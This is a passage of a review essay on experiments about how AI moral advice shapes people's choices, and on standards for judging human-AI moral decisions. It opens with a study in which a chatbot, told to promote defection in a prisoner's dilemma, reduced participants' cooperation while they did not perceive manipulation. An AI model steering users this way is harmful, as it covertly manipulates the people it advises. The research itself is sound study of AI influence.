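Users can't always tell which of the two they are getting. In Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra's *AI Advice and Cooperation* (2024), 500 US residents played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. If both players cooperated, each got 50 pence, and if both defected, each got 20. If only one defected, the defector got 70 pence and the other got 10.

Most participants could first talk with a chatbot for four minutes, and about three-quarters asked it for advice about the game. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote either cooperation or defection. Some participants knew about this bias and knew that the other player's chatbot had the same one. The researchers' statistical model implies these rates of cooperation:

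| Chatbot | Bias not disclosed | Bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promotes defection | 54% | 26% |

Without a chatbot, 79% of participants cooperated. When people didn't know the chatbots were biased, the one that promoted defection made them much less cooperative, while the one that promoted cooperation had no effect. Participants generally didn't think the chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

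Disclosing the bias made the effect larger. Aharon and colleagues take this to show that people are influenced by a chatbot even when they know it is biased. But a player who knows that a chatbot is also urging the other player to defect has good reason to expect defection, and to defect herself rather than end up with 10 pence, even if she ignores her own chatbot.

The results without disclosure resemble those of the die-rolling experiment, where the AI could make people more selfish but not less. In the donation experiment, however, Claude made people more generous. It had about ten minutes to describe what a donation would do for children, which may be more effective than a short appeal to be honest.

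The advice Leib and colleagues tested was also closer to persuasion than it first appears, because its original writers could earn a bonus only if readers acted in a particular way. Most of the clear evidence that AI changes what people do therefore comes from systems set up to promote one outcome. Babin and Chauhan's hedged AI advice is an exception, but their players had at most about a dollar at stake in each game.

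## What makes people accept or reject the advice

Good reasons add little to the influence of an AI's moral advice. In two of the three experiments that randomly varied the reasons, people followed a bare recommendation about as readily as one with a sensible argument. In the third, reasons made a large difference, but the researchers' description of their measure leaves some doubt about the result. The evidence on shared values, the adviser's role and the person's age is weaker.

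Researchers can randomly assign what the adviser says, how well it has performed so far and whose name is on the advice, but not a person's age or confidence. If confident and unsure people respond differently to the advice, the cause may therefore be something other than their confidence.

### Whether reasons help

In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice influenced people at least as much without an argument as with one. When the advice included an argument, the share of people who judged it right to push the stranger was 43 percentage points higher among those advised to push than among those advised not to. Without an argument, the gap was 54 points. When the researchers attributed the same texts to an unnamed "moral advisor", the gap was 57 points with the argument and 59 without. Allowing for chance, the arguments could have added perhaps three points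 to the advice's influence, averaged over the two sources, but hardly more.

As in their earlier experiment, the researchers excluded everyone who misremembered the advice or its source, which can exaggerate the effect of advice. Of those who remained, 666 had read an argument with the advice and 603 had not. If the two groups started out equal in size, somewhat more people failed the checks after reading advice without an argument, so the exaggeration may be greater in that group. But the difference is too small to suggest a large bias.

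Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think that people adopt the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the same text as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority, but people may just expect less of a chatbot and so be more impressed by a competent answer. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version, is more cautious and says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

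People may also have learned little from the arguments, which were general ones about sacrificing one life to save five. Anyone who has just read the footbridge case already knows what is at stake. The experiment didn't test arguments that point out something the person had overlooked, like the house purchase in the case of the affair.

Advice with reasons is also longer than advice without them, and length alone could make it more persuasive. Landes and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment with 663 people in the UK. In one case, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. After participants gave an initial judgement, an AI recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the case to make it equally long. A third group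 read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at the lower price.

On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that the recommendation with good reasons moved them about 10 points. That difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with good reasons doubling the recommendation's effect, so the footbridge experiment is stronger evidence that good reasons add little. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this backlash and advise caution about it.

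#### The experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. Participants in Russia answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley cases after hearing other answers, which contradicted the usual moral view in 12 of the dilemmas. Some participants heard these answers from six people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. The rest heard them from a robotic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. The voice either gave only its answer or added a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option would preserve more lives.

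The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that gave only answers, by 0.80 standard deviations. The average person who heard reasons conformed more than about 79% of those who heard only answers. With only about 41 people in each group, the true difference could be from roughly 0.35 to 1.25 standard deviations.

| | Krügel and colleagues | Landes and colleagues | Venerina and colleagues |
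|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,269 in the US | 663 in the UK | 165 in Russia, including a control group |
| Cases | The footbridge dilemma | One of two everyday conflicts | 18 dilemmas like the trolley cases |
| Advice | Written, for or against the sacrifice | Written, for the selfish option | Spoken, usually against the accepted view |
| Measure | One yes-or-no judgement | Change on a 100-point scale | Average distance from a set of reference answers |
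| Effect of reasons | None detected | None detected for good reasons | Large |

The results may conflict because the advice differed in how strange it seemed. Many sensible people would sell the laptop for $300, and many people feel torn about the footbridge, so a recommendation without reasons may seem good enough to follow in these cases. The robotic voice, however, kept giving answers that most people reject. In interviews, participants who had heard no reasons often attributed these answers to a faulty machine that needed more training. One participant who had heard reasons said they had considered an option categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the people involved were in the same position.

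If this explanation is right, reasons matter most when the advice would otherwise look like a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving people ordinary and surprising advice, each with and without reasons. Other differences could also explain the conflict. Reasons made the AI's spoken answers longer, and participants had to say their answers aloud, which may have made them want to sound reasonable.

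The measure has a more basic problem. Venerina and colleagues say they took their reference answers from the control group, which heard no advice, and that being closer to those answers means more conformity. But the AI contradicted the control group's answers, so anyone who followed it should have ended up further from them. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the AI's reasons made people follow it less. The interviews fit the researchers' interpretation better, and they may have measured the distance from the AI's answers and misdescribed it. Until they clear this up, the experiment is a poor reason to doubt the two larger ones.

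Venerina and colleagues also compared what participants said aloud with what they wrote on a private form. The spoken and written answers differed in 56% of cases when people had heard the human group, but in less than 3% when they had heard either AI. People seem to have agreed with the group to fit in, while any influence the AI had also showed in their private answers.

### The adviser's record and what it recommends

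In the earlier experiment by Landes and colleagues, a history of bad advice had little effect on how people received an AI's later advice. The 490 participants first asked the AI about problems of their choice. One version gave sensible answers, while another gave useless ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's advice 71 points lower than the sensible version's on a 100-point scale.

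Both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma, recommending either the selfish or the altruistic option. The two recommendations pushed people's judgements 24 points apart with the sensible version and 29 points apart with the useless one. This difference could be due to chance, but the sensible version could have had an advantage of at most about 5 points. Participants had seen only three earlier answers, though, and may have thought that the useless version was now working properly. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for months might take its record more seriously.

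The content of the recommendation matters more. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation with four studies, tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Deontological advice, which opposed the sacrifice, reliably changed people's choices whether it came from an AI or a human. Utilitarian advice had little effect. The 12-country study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, also found that deontological advice from an AI had more influence, which fits Myers and Everett's finding that people distrust utilitarian advisers. But when Lyu and colleagues built a deontological chatbot and a utilitarian one, each was about equally good at strengthening the outlook it favoured. Their participants could discuss each case, so utilitarian advice may need more explaining.

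Wolff also gave people advice from a human and an AI at once. When the two disagreed, people chose according to the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for either source. In another of the studies, people who found the advice helpful were more likely to revise an earlier decision. This is a correlation, and revising the decision may instead have led people to rate the advice as more helpful, because they had a motive to think well of advice they had followed.

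### Whether the AI shares the person's values

People tend to trust an AI that shares their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) found this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, a study of 89 people who rated how similar various artificial agents' values were to their own. But the study measured trust, and experiments on moral advice have repeatedly found that people can trust an adviser less and still follow its advice just as much.

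In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose which patient should receive a kidney. Some participants got no AI recommendations, some got recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, and some got them from an AI with different values. The AI with different values affected people's decisions more overall. But when the AI disagreed with a participant, the participant was more likely to switch if the AI had similar values.

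Invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose each participant judges 100 cases.

| | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI disagrees with the person | 20 | 60 |
| Cases in which the person then switches | 8 | 15 |
| Share of disagreements that lead to a switch | 40% | 25% |
| Share of all decisions that change | 8% | 15% |

The AI whose values are similar to the woman's changes her mind in a larger share of their disagreements than the less similar AI does. But it changes fewer of her decisions overall, because it seldom tells her she is wrong.

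The experiment doesn't show that people listen more carefully to an AI that shares their values. Random assignment supports only the comparison over all cases, and the two AIs disagree with people about different cases. An AI with similar values will mostly disagree with people when the choice is close, such as between two patients with almost equal claims, and people change their minds more easily about close choices.

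In the example, suppose the dissimilar AI disagrees with the person in the same 20 close cases, and also in 40 clear ones. If she switches in 8 of the close cases and 7 of the clear ones, she switches 15 times in all and has treated the two AIs exactly alike. To find out whether shared values themselves matter, researchers would have to make both AIs disagree with people about the same cases.

Narayanan and colleagues report that the effect came from the values the AI displayed in its recommendations and did not depend on whether people saw the AI as similar to themselves. That fits the idea that the cases made the difference. However, preliminary results in *Following AI or Humans?*, a report on research in progress, suggest that perceived similarity does matter. People overrode rule-based advice more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, but treated empathy-based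 advice the same from either. The researchers attribute this pattern to how similar people felt to the adviser.

### Shared reasons and shared verdicts

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an adviser who agrees with them about what to do but for reasons they don't care about, or one who starts from what they care about but reaches the opposite conclusion. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, first filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

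One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. Someone who cares more about the people close to her than about achievement saw these replies:

- The first adviser told her to go, because being there shows that she cares.
- The second told her to go, because turning up would strengthen her reputation.
- The third told her to stay at home, because caring about a friend also means not overextending herself.

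Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but not their "verdict", in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the first kind and 29% for the second. The third kind's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that starts from their own values. But the study took a person's "verdict" to be the option their questionnaire answers favoured, and didn't ask what they would do in each dilemma. Someone who values friendship may still think the presentation matters more tonight, in which case the third adviser is the one that agrees with her.

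The result may also come from how the researchers set up the choice. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the person's values favoured, so people who wanted that recommendation could pick either one. If people ignored the reasons, wanted that recommendation 60% of the time, and picked between the two advisers at random, the three advisers would get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices, which is almost exactly what happened. When two advisers recommended the same option, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference to which one people chose.

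The researchers wrote replies for a fourth adviser, which recommended the opposite option for reasons the person cared less about, but they showed each participant only three of the four advisers. Showing all four would have helped test whether shared reasons made the third adviser popular, because they would not explain its popularity if people chose the fourth just as often.

### Consulting an AI and letting it act

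The more an AI would do on a person's behalf, the more often people refuse to use it. Park and colleagues asked the same participants which of the three advisers, if any, they would use in new situations. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the AI, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative, because everyone answered both questions about the same six tasks, such as apologising to someone, dividing a donation among charities and screening job applicants. The drafting tasks were different. Differences between people or tasks therefore can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. But people who have just said whether they would consult an AI may feel they ought to be stricter about letting it act.

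The preference for the third adviser also disappeared in these tasks, and participants did not clearly prefer any other adviser. They had to choose without seeing the advice, so this change may have little to do with how much control the AI would have.

People with a stronger preference for one value over another were more likely to refuse help. The third of participants with the strongest preferences rejected consulting any adviser in 17% of answers and rejected a draft in 41%, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the weakest preferences. If people behave this way in ordinary life, those who ask chatbots for moral advice will tend to have less settled priorities than those who don't.

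All of these choices were hypothetical, and none tested whether people would follow the advice. In the drone simulation by Tolmeijer and colleagues, it made no clear difference whether the AI advised people or made the decision unless they overruled it. People may care much more about an AI's role when they are deciding whether to use one than when they are using it.

### Forecasts from an AI

An AI can also influence a moral decision without recommending anything. In an online experiment on kidney allocation, people chose between two patients after reading how long each had waited, how severe their disease was, whether they had once donated a kidney, and how likely they were to survive five years after a transplant. The survival forecast influenced people more when the researchers attributed it to an AI than when they attributed it to a doctor. This difference came mostly from people under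 40.

People also gave less weight to the other facts when the forecast came from an AI. They may have assumed that the AI had already taken those facts into account. That could be reasonable for disease severity, which may affect survival. But a past donation matters because rewarding it may seem fair, and a survival forecast doesn't measure fairness. People who treat the forecast as a summary of everything relevant can leave moral considerations out of the decision without anyone having argued against them.

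Relying on an AI for forecasts makes more sense than relying on it for moral verdicts, because doctors can eventually check the forecasts against which patients survived. But it may be hard to keep a forecast from influencing the verdict. Even when two patients had the same forecast, seeing it changed how people weighed the other facts.

### Doubt and age

If people use advice to escape from a hard choice, it should have the most influence on those who are least sure. Tamura and colleagues found some support for this when they gave people ChatGPT's arguments against their verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases. People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it in both cases, and people with little confidence in their initial judgement were more likely to reverse it in the switch case. But the study had no group that reconsidered without ChatGPT's arguments,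 so it can't show whether doubt makes people more open to advice or just less consistent.

Tamura and colleagues were mainly interested in age. They compared 56 people aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83.

| | Younger people who reversed | Older people who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch case | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge case | 32% | 41% |

Across the two cases combined, the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older people moved significantly further along the scale than younger people in the switch case, but not in the footbridge case. They also started out more confident, so doubt doesn't explain why they moved more.

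The researchers think some older people rely on the AI because thinking through a dilemma takes them more effort. In the footbridge case, older people who reversed their verdict had scored lower on nine of ten tests of mental ability than those who didn't. There was no such pattern in the switch case, or among younger people in either case.

Experience with chatbots could also matter, since an unfamiliar technology may seem more authoritative. Only 12% of the older people had ever used an LLM, compared with 84% of the younger ones. Age still predicted reversals in the switch case after the researchers adjusted for experience, but so few older people had used an LLM that the adjustment can't reliably separate the effects of age and experience.

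The older people may instead have liked the arguments better. Most participants initially approved of the sacrifice in the switch case, so most heard arguments against it, and earlier research suggests that older people are more inclined to reject such sacrifices. The gap between the age groups was smaller in the footbridge case, where most participants heard arguments in favour of the sacrifice.

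## What it would mean for joint moral judgement to be better

To find out whether people judge better with an AI's moral advice, researchers need a standard of correctness. They have mostly developed tests of moral judgement to score AI systems working alone. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 such papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 75% compared the AI's answers with reference answers, 41% checked whether its answers were consistent, and 39% assessed its reasoning. Some papers did more than one of these.

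The same tests could be used to score a person, an AI and the two together. When a person makes the decision, it also matters whether she has the facts right and would stand by the decision on reflection.

### Agreement with other people

The simplest standard counts a judgement as correct if most people, or most experts, share it. The case for it is that people's mistakes can cancel out. If three people each judge 70% of cases correctly and err independently, the majority will be right in 78% of cases (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Experts may do better because they have spent longer on the arguments.

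Several of the tests in the survey take their answers from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. If most voters thought the woman who knows about the affair was wrong to keep quiet, such a test would count keeping quiet as a mistake.

The main weakness of using agreement with most people as the standard is that people learn their morals from one another, so their mistakes often aren't independent. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with mathematics, where a machine that perfectly predicted people's answers would get some wrong, because people make common errors such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. On this standard, someone who is right when most people are wrong gets a lower score, and an AI that talks her out of her view counts as improving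 her judgement.

Using experts still leaves the problem of choosing which experts, since Catholic theologians and utilitarian philosophers would supply different answers. Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, and that different ways of combining their judgements give different results. The combined judgement can also contradict itself.

### Consistency

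If someone gives opposite verdicts on two cases that are alike in every morally relevant way, at least one verdict must be wrong. Consistency is an attractive standard because a researcher can find such errors without knowing which verdict is right.

Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, found a striking case. They asked 82 people, mostly students, which of two groups of patients the UK's National Health Service should treat. Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health, which counts as 1 on a scale where death counts as 0. Three of the groups were:

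| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 48 | 27 | 19 |
| Health without treatment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gain for each patient | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Total gain | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 |

Utilitarians would treat B rather than A because the total gain is larger. People who give priority to the worst off would also treat B, because its patients are in worse health, and so would anyone who cares about both. These views cover all the standard theories of justice. Yet 58% of the 79 people in the analysis preferred A.

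Voorhoeve and colleagues explain this with a "similarity heuristic". If two options look similar in one respect and different in another, people ignore the first respect and choose based on the second. Gains of 0.05 and 0.09 look similar, but 48 and 27 patients don't, so people help the larger group. This rule fitted the choices of about two-fifths of participants better than the alternatives, such as always helping the worst off.

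The heuristic didn't reflect a consistent preference for larger groups. In another choice, participants could treat 50 people in fairly good health (0.80) or ten people close to death (0.05). Half of all participants preferred A to B but treated the ten in this choice, although treating the 50 would have produced a slightly larger total gain.

The heuristic also produces circular preferences. A majority preferred A to B and B to C, but 58% preferred C to A, presumably because the gap in health was now large enough to notice. About 35% of individual participants had circular preferences of the kind the heuristic predicts, and only 5% had other circular preferences. If people were just making careless mistakes, the two kinds should have been about equally common.

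The display may have encouraged the heuristic, since it showed the number of patients in larger type than the health scores and didn't state the gains. Someone could also defend choosing A over B by saying that a health difference of 0.04 is too small to matter. But the same defence supports choosing B over C, and together these choices lead to choosing A over C, which most participants rejected.

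An AI could easily point out a circle like this. But consistency is limited as a standard because there is more than one way to remove the circle, and some ways make the choices worse. Someone who always treats the richest patients is as consistent as someone who always treats the larger group. Deciding which cases are morally alike is also a moral judgement. For example, a person who treats her brother differently from a stranger is inconsistent only if the family relationship makes no moral difference.

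### What the person would judge on reflection

Giubilini and Savulescu want an adviser to follow the user's own principles. On that view, the best judgement is the one she would reach after thinking it through with the relevant facts. Her first answer can therefore be wrong even when judged by her own values.

It is difficult to find out what she would judge. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about patients should count, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a fact mattered. Two did so about a patient's dependents when asked for their reasons. Another had said the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't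 count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

These people were reflecting, as the standard requires. But a researcher who had stopped the interview ten minutes earlier would have recorded a different view, and nobody knows whether another hour would have changed it again.

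A larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), suggests that much of this change isn't the result of better thinking. In it, 404 people chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with no advice in between. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when there were more considerations on each side.

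Some people's choices seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or their attention lapsed. Others considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A later answer is therefore not always more thoughtful, and Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should match a person's earlier judgement, the later one, an average of the two, or none of these.

One possible test is to give people the best arguments on both sides in a random order. If they ended up with the same view whatever the order, researchers could measure the human-AI pair's judgement against that view. If they mostly agreed with whatever they heard last, as the military cadets may have done, there would be no reflective judgement to measure against. Researchers should also keep the AI under test out of this process, because if it helps the woman reflect and she then approves of its advice, her approval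 is weak evidence that the advice was good.

### The quality of the reasons

Another approach is to score the reasoning without scoring the verdict. Two people can both reason well and still disagree about whether to reveal the affair, and if they agree, that doesn't show that either reasoned well.

Researchers do this with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. An expert read a dilemma and wrote at least 20 criteria for it, each covering a single point. The criteria fell under five headings:

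- identifying the relevant considerations and assumptions
- setting out the reasoning clearly
- explaining how conflicting considerations weigh against each other
- helping the person see the available options and what they would lead to
- avoiding illegal or harmful advice

The expert also gave each criterion a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. In the affair case, noticing that the friend is about to buy a house with her husband might get +3, and recommending that the woman break into the husband's phone might get −3. A second expert then reviewed the rubric and could add or edit criteria. To score an answer, an AI marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weights of the met criteria raise or lower the score.

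A rubric could still favour one verdict. To check for this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1. This suggests that the rubrics as a whole don't favour one verdict, but opposite biases in individual dilemmas could have cancelled out. Both averages were also far below a perfect score, even though experts had written the arguments to be good.

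The score's main weakness is that it depends heavily on how experts word the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had AI models check 11,450 of the criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. The models judged 44% of them too specific and rewrote them, and the average score of 13 AI systems rose from 71 to 89 out of 100. A person and an AI working together could therefore appear to gain or lose 18 points because of wording alone. The increase doesn't prove that the original criteria were wrong, because loosening a test raises scores even if the original was fair.

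The lists are also incomplete. When Zhu and Lazar had AI systems write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, the experts' rubrics and the AIs' rubrics each included many points that the other left out.

Rubrics also give credit for mentioning a consideration, which is easier than weighing it correctly. If an AI supplies a long list of considerations and the person copies it without understanding, the pair's score will rise. Hills would want to know whether the woman could explain the reasons herself and use them in the next case, so a fair test would also score her afterwards without the AI.

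Reasoning well includes noticing what one doesn't know. Before advising the woman, a good adviser might ask what she actually saw and whether her friend already knows. Kilov and colleagues had 590 members of the public compare pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, and one of the five questions they asked was which answer better identified further information that might matter. As with ratings of AI advice, though, people may prefer the answer they agree with or the one that reads better. Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether an AI can tell when it needs to know more.

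### The facts behind the verdict

Many moral verdicts depend on facts. Whether the woman should tell her friend depends partly on whether the affair is real and how her friend would take the news. Researchers can check some factual beliefs without settling any moral question, so factual accuracy is the least controversial of the standards.

It is also the usual standard in research on how people and AIs work together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss studies in which people and AIs make predictions that researchers can compare with the truth. One of their examples is a dermatologist who uses an AI to help judge whether a skin lesion is malignant.

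The obvious weakness is that people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, as in the experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues, where everyone had the same numbers. Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a single decision was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is better to score people's advance forecasts over many cases.

### A pair that gets better and worse at once

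Suppose a woman on a hospital committee has to choose which patients to treat, comparing groups A, B and C two at a time. On her own, she answers as the majority did, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She then consults an AI, which points out that her preferences are circular. One AI might suggest always treating the patients in worse health, and another always treating the larger group. Suppose also that, on reflection, she would want to help those in worse health.

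| | A or B | B or C | A or C | Agrees with the majority | Consistent | Agrees with her reflective view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | A | B | C | 3 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| With the AI that favours worse health | B | C | C | 1 of 3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| With the AI that favours the larger group | A | B | A | 2 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 3 |

With the AI that favours worse health, she becomes more consistent and closer to her own reflective view, but agrees with the majority less. With the AI that favours the larger group, she also becomes consistent, but does worse on the other two standards. All three of her choices now conflict with every standard theory of justice, up from two. Neither AI makes her more accurate about the facts, because her beliefs about the patients don't change.

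Researchers who picked a standard after seeing these results could report that AI had either improved or worsened her judgement. They should therefore name the standard in advance, and preferably report results for several.

### What a realist, a relativist and a sceptic could accept

The choice of standard depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

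Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. To them, a pair judges better if it gets more of these truths right, and all five standards are only evidence of that. Agreement is good evidence if people reached their views independently. Consistency is necessary for being right about everything, but someone can become more consistent by giving up a true belief.

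A relativist thinks moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. If the relevant standards are the person's own, her reflective judgement is close to being correct by definition. If they are her society's, majority opinion matters more, but a majority can still misapply its own standards, as the participants who ignored small differences in health may have done.

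Moral sceptics think that no moral claims are true, or that nobody can know which ones are. They therefore deny that a pair can come closer to the moral truth, or at least that anyone could know it had. They can still accept that the woman now has fewer false beliefs about her friend's situation, or that her decisions fit her own aims better.

Realists, relativists and sceptics could therefore all welcome an AI that corrects a factual mistake or reveals a contradiction. They disagree about someone whose only possible error is moral. One example is a father who believes his adult daughters must obey him in everything, has his facts right, is consistent, and would not change his mind however long he reflected. If an AI persuades him otherwise, a realist who thinks he was wrong will call this an improvement. A relativist who judges by the father's own standards can't call it one, and a sceptic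 can say only that his daughters are better off.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest evaluating moral judgement without settling such questions, by testing whether an adviser is reasonable. A reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, has adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This suits a society whose members disagree but have to cooperate. But somebody still has to decide what range is acceptable. And if both telling the friend and keeping quiet fall within it, the range can't show that the pair's verdict is better than the woman's.

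### A good record as evidence

Even with an agreed standard, there is usually no way to check a moral decision when it is made. The friend may want to know whether to trust a judgement the woman reached with a chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues answer this kind of question for predictions, based on how well the person and the AI have done together in the past.

Their argument concerns "complementarity", another term for synergy. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. If a pair has repeatedly done better than either member alone, that is evidence that their way of working together is reliable. A patient or a regulator then has some reason to accept the pair's next answer before anyone can check it.

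Ferrario and colleagues don't think complementarity is necessary for reliability. If the AI never makes a mistake, no pair can do better, yet a person who always follows it will be perfectly reliable. Complementarity isn't sufficient either, because it only compares the pair with the person and the AI alone. If the person and the AI are each wrong in 60 of 100 cases and the pair is wrong in 55, the pair does better than both but is still wrong more often than right. So other evidence matters too, such as whether the question is well defined, whether the person knows how the AI tends to fail, and whether anyone checks the results again after an update.

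They also weigh the gain against what it costs:

net gain = (errors of the better one alone − errors of the pair) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest reduction in errors that would justify one more unit of cost. Say the AI alone makes 20 errors in 100 cases, the person alone makes 30, and the pair makes 16 but takes ten extra hours. The pair makes four fewer errors than the AI alone. If each extra hour must prevent at least half an error to be worthwhile, λ is 0.5 and the net gain is 4 − (0.5 × 10) = −1, so the collaboration isn't worth the time. Where a moral mistake would ruin someone's life, λ should be much lower.

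The argument is about predictions with known answers, so applying it to moral judgement requires one of the five standards to define an error. It applies most easily to the facts. If a pair has often been right about how people react to bad news, the friend has reason to trust its forecast of how she would react. If the standard is majority opinion, a good record would show only that the pair predicts well what most people think. If the standard is the person's reflective judgement, researchers would need to interview her at length about every case, and her views might change before they had finished.

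## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

People who get advice from an AI usually judge better than they would alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. This finding comes from tasks with known answers, such as diagnosing illnesses and spotting fake reviews. If researchers also had an agreed standard for marking every moral verdict right or wrong, whether the person and the AI together beat the better of the two would depend mostly on what happened when they disagreed.

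### What the person rescues and what she spoils

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi sort cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final judgement were each right.

The table applies these patterns to the earlier example, in which a person is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 24 cases, and the person follows it in 16 of them. Only the person is right in 14 cases, and she keeps her own view in 10 of them.

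| Person at first | AI | Final judgement | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The final judgement is right in 56 + 10 + 16 = 82 cases, and the AI alone is right in 56 + 16 + 8 = 80. Both sums include the 56 and the 16, so the difference comes from the other two numbers:

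pair − AI alone = AI errors the person rescues − correct AI answers she spoils = 10 − 8 = 2

The comparison with the person alone works the same way. She gains the 16 cases in which she accepts a correction and loses the 4 in which she gives up a right answer:

pair − person alone = corrections accepted − right answers given up = 16 − 4 = 12

Synergy requires the person and AI together to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI is the better judge, the pair only has to beat the AI, because it then also beats the person.

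Small changes in the person's habits can reverse the result. If she keeps her own view in only 7 of the 14 cases where she alone is right, and still replaces 8 of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, the pair gets 79 right, one fewer than the AI alone.

To beat the AI, she must be more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times as likely to keep her view when it is right as when it is wrong. In the first version she keeps 71% of her right views and 33% of her wrong ones, a ratio of 2.1. In the second version the ratio is 1.5, too low to beat the AI.

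This reasoning assumes that the pair always keeps a verdict that the person and the AI share, which is why two rows of the table contain zeros. But a person can change her mind even when the AI agrees with her. Campagner and colleagues show that the pair can still beat the better of the two, as long as the net gain from settling disagreements exceeds any net loss from abandoning shared verdicts.

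### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Error correlation is the degree to which the person and the AI make errors on the same cases. In the next table, the person is still right in 70 cases and the AI in 80, but their errors overlap much more in the second row.

| Errors | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Neither right | Best possible score | Score with the same habits |
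|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 94 | 82 |
| Correlated | 68 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 82 | about 77 |

With correlated errors, a pair that always knew whom to believe would score only two points higher than the AI alone. If the person settles disagreements as she did before, she corrects 1.4 of the AI's errors on average and replaces 4 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Even if she never gave up a right answer of her own, the pair would outscore the AI only if she followed it in at least 11 of the 12 cases where it alone is right.

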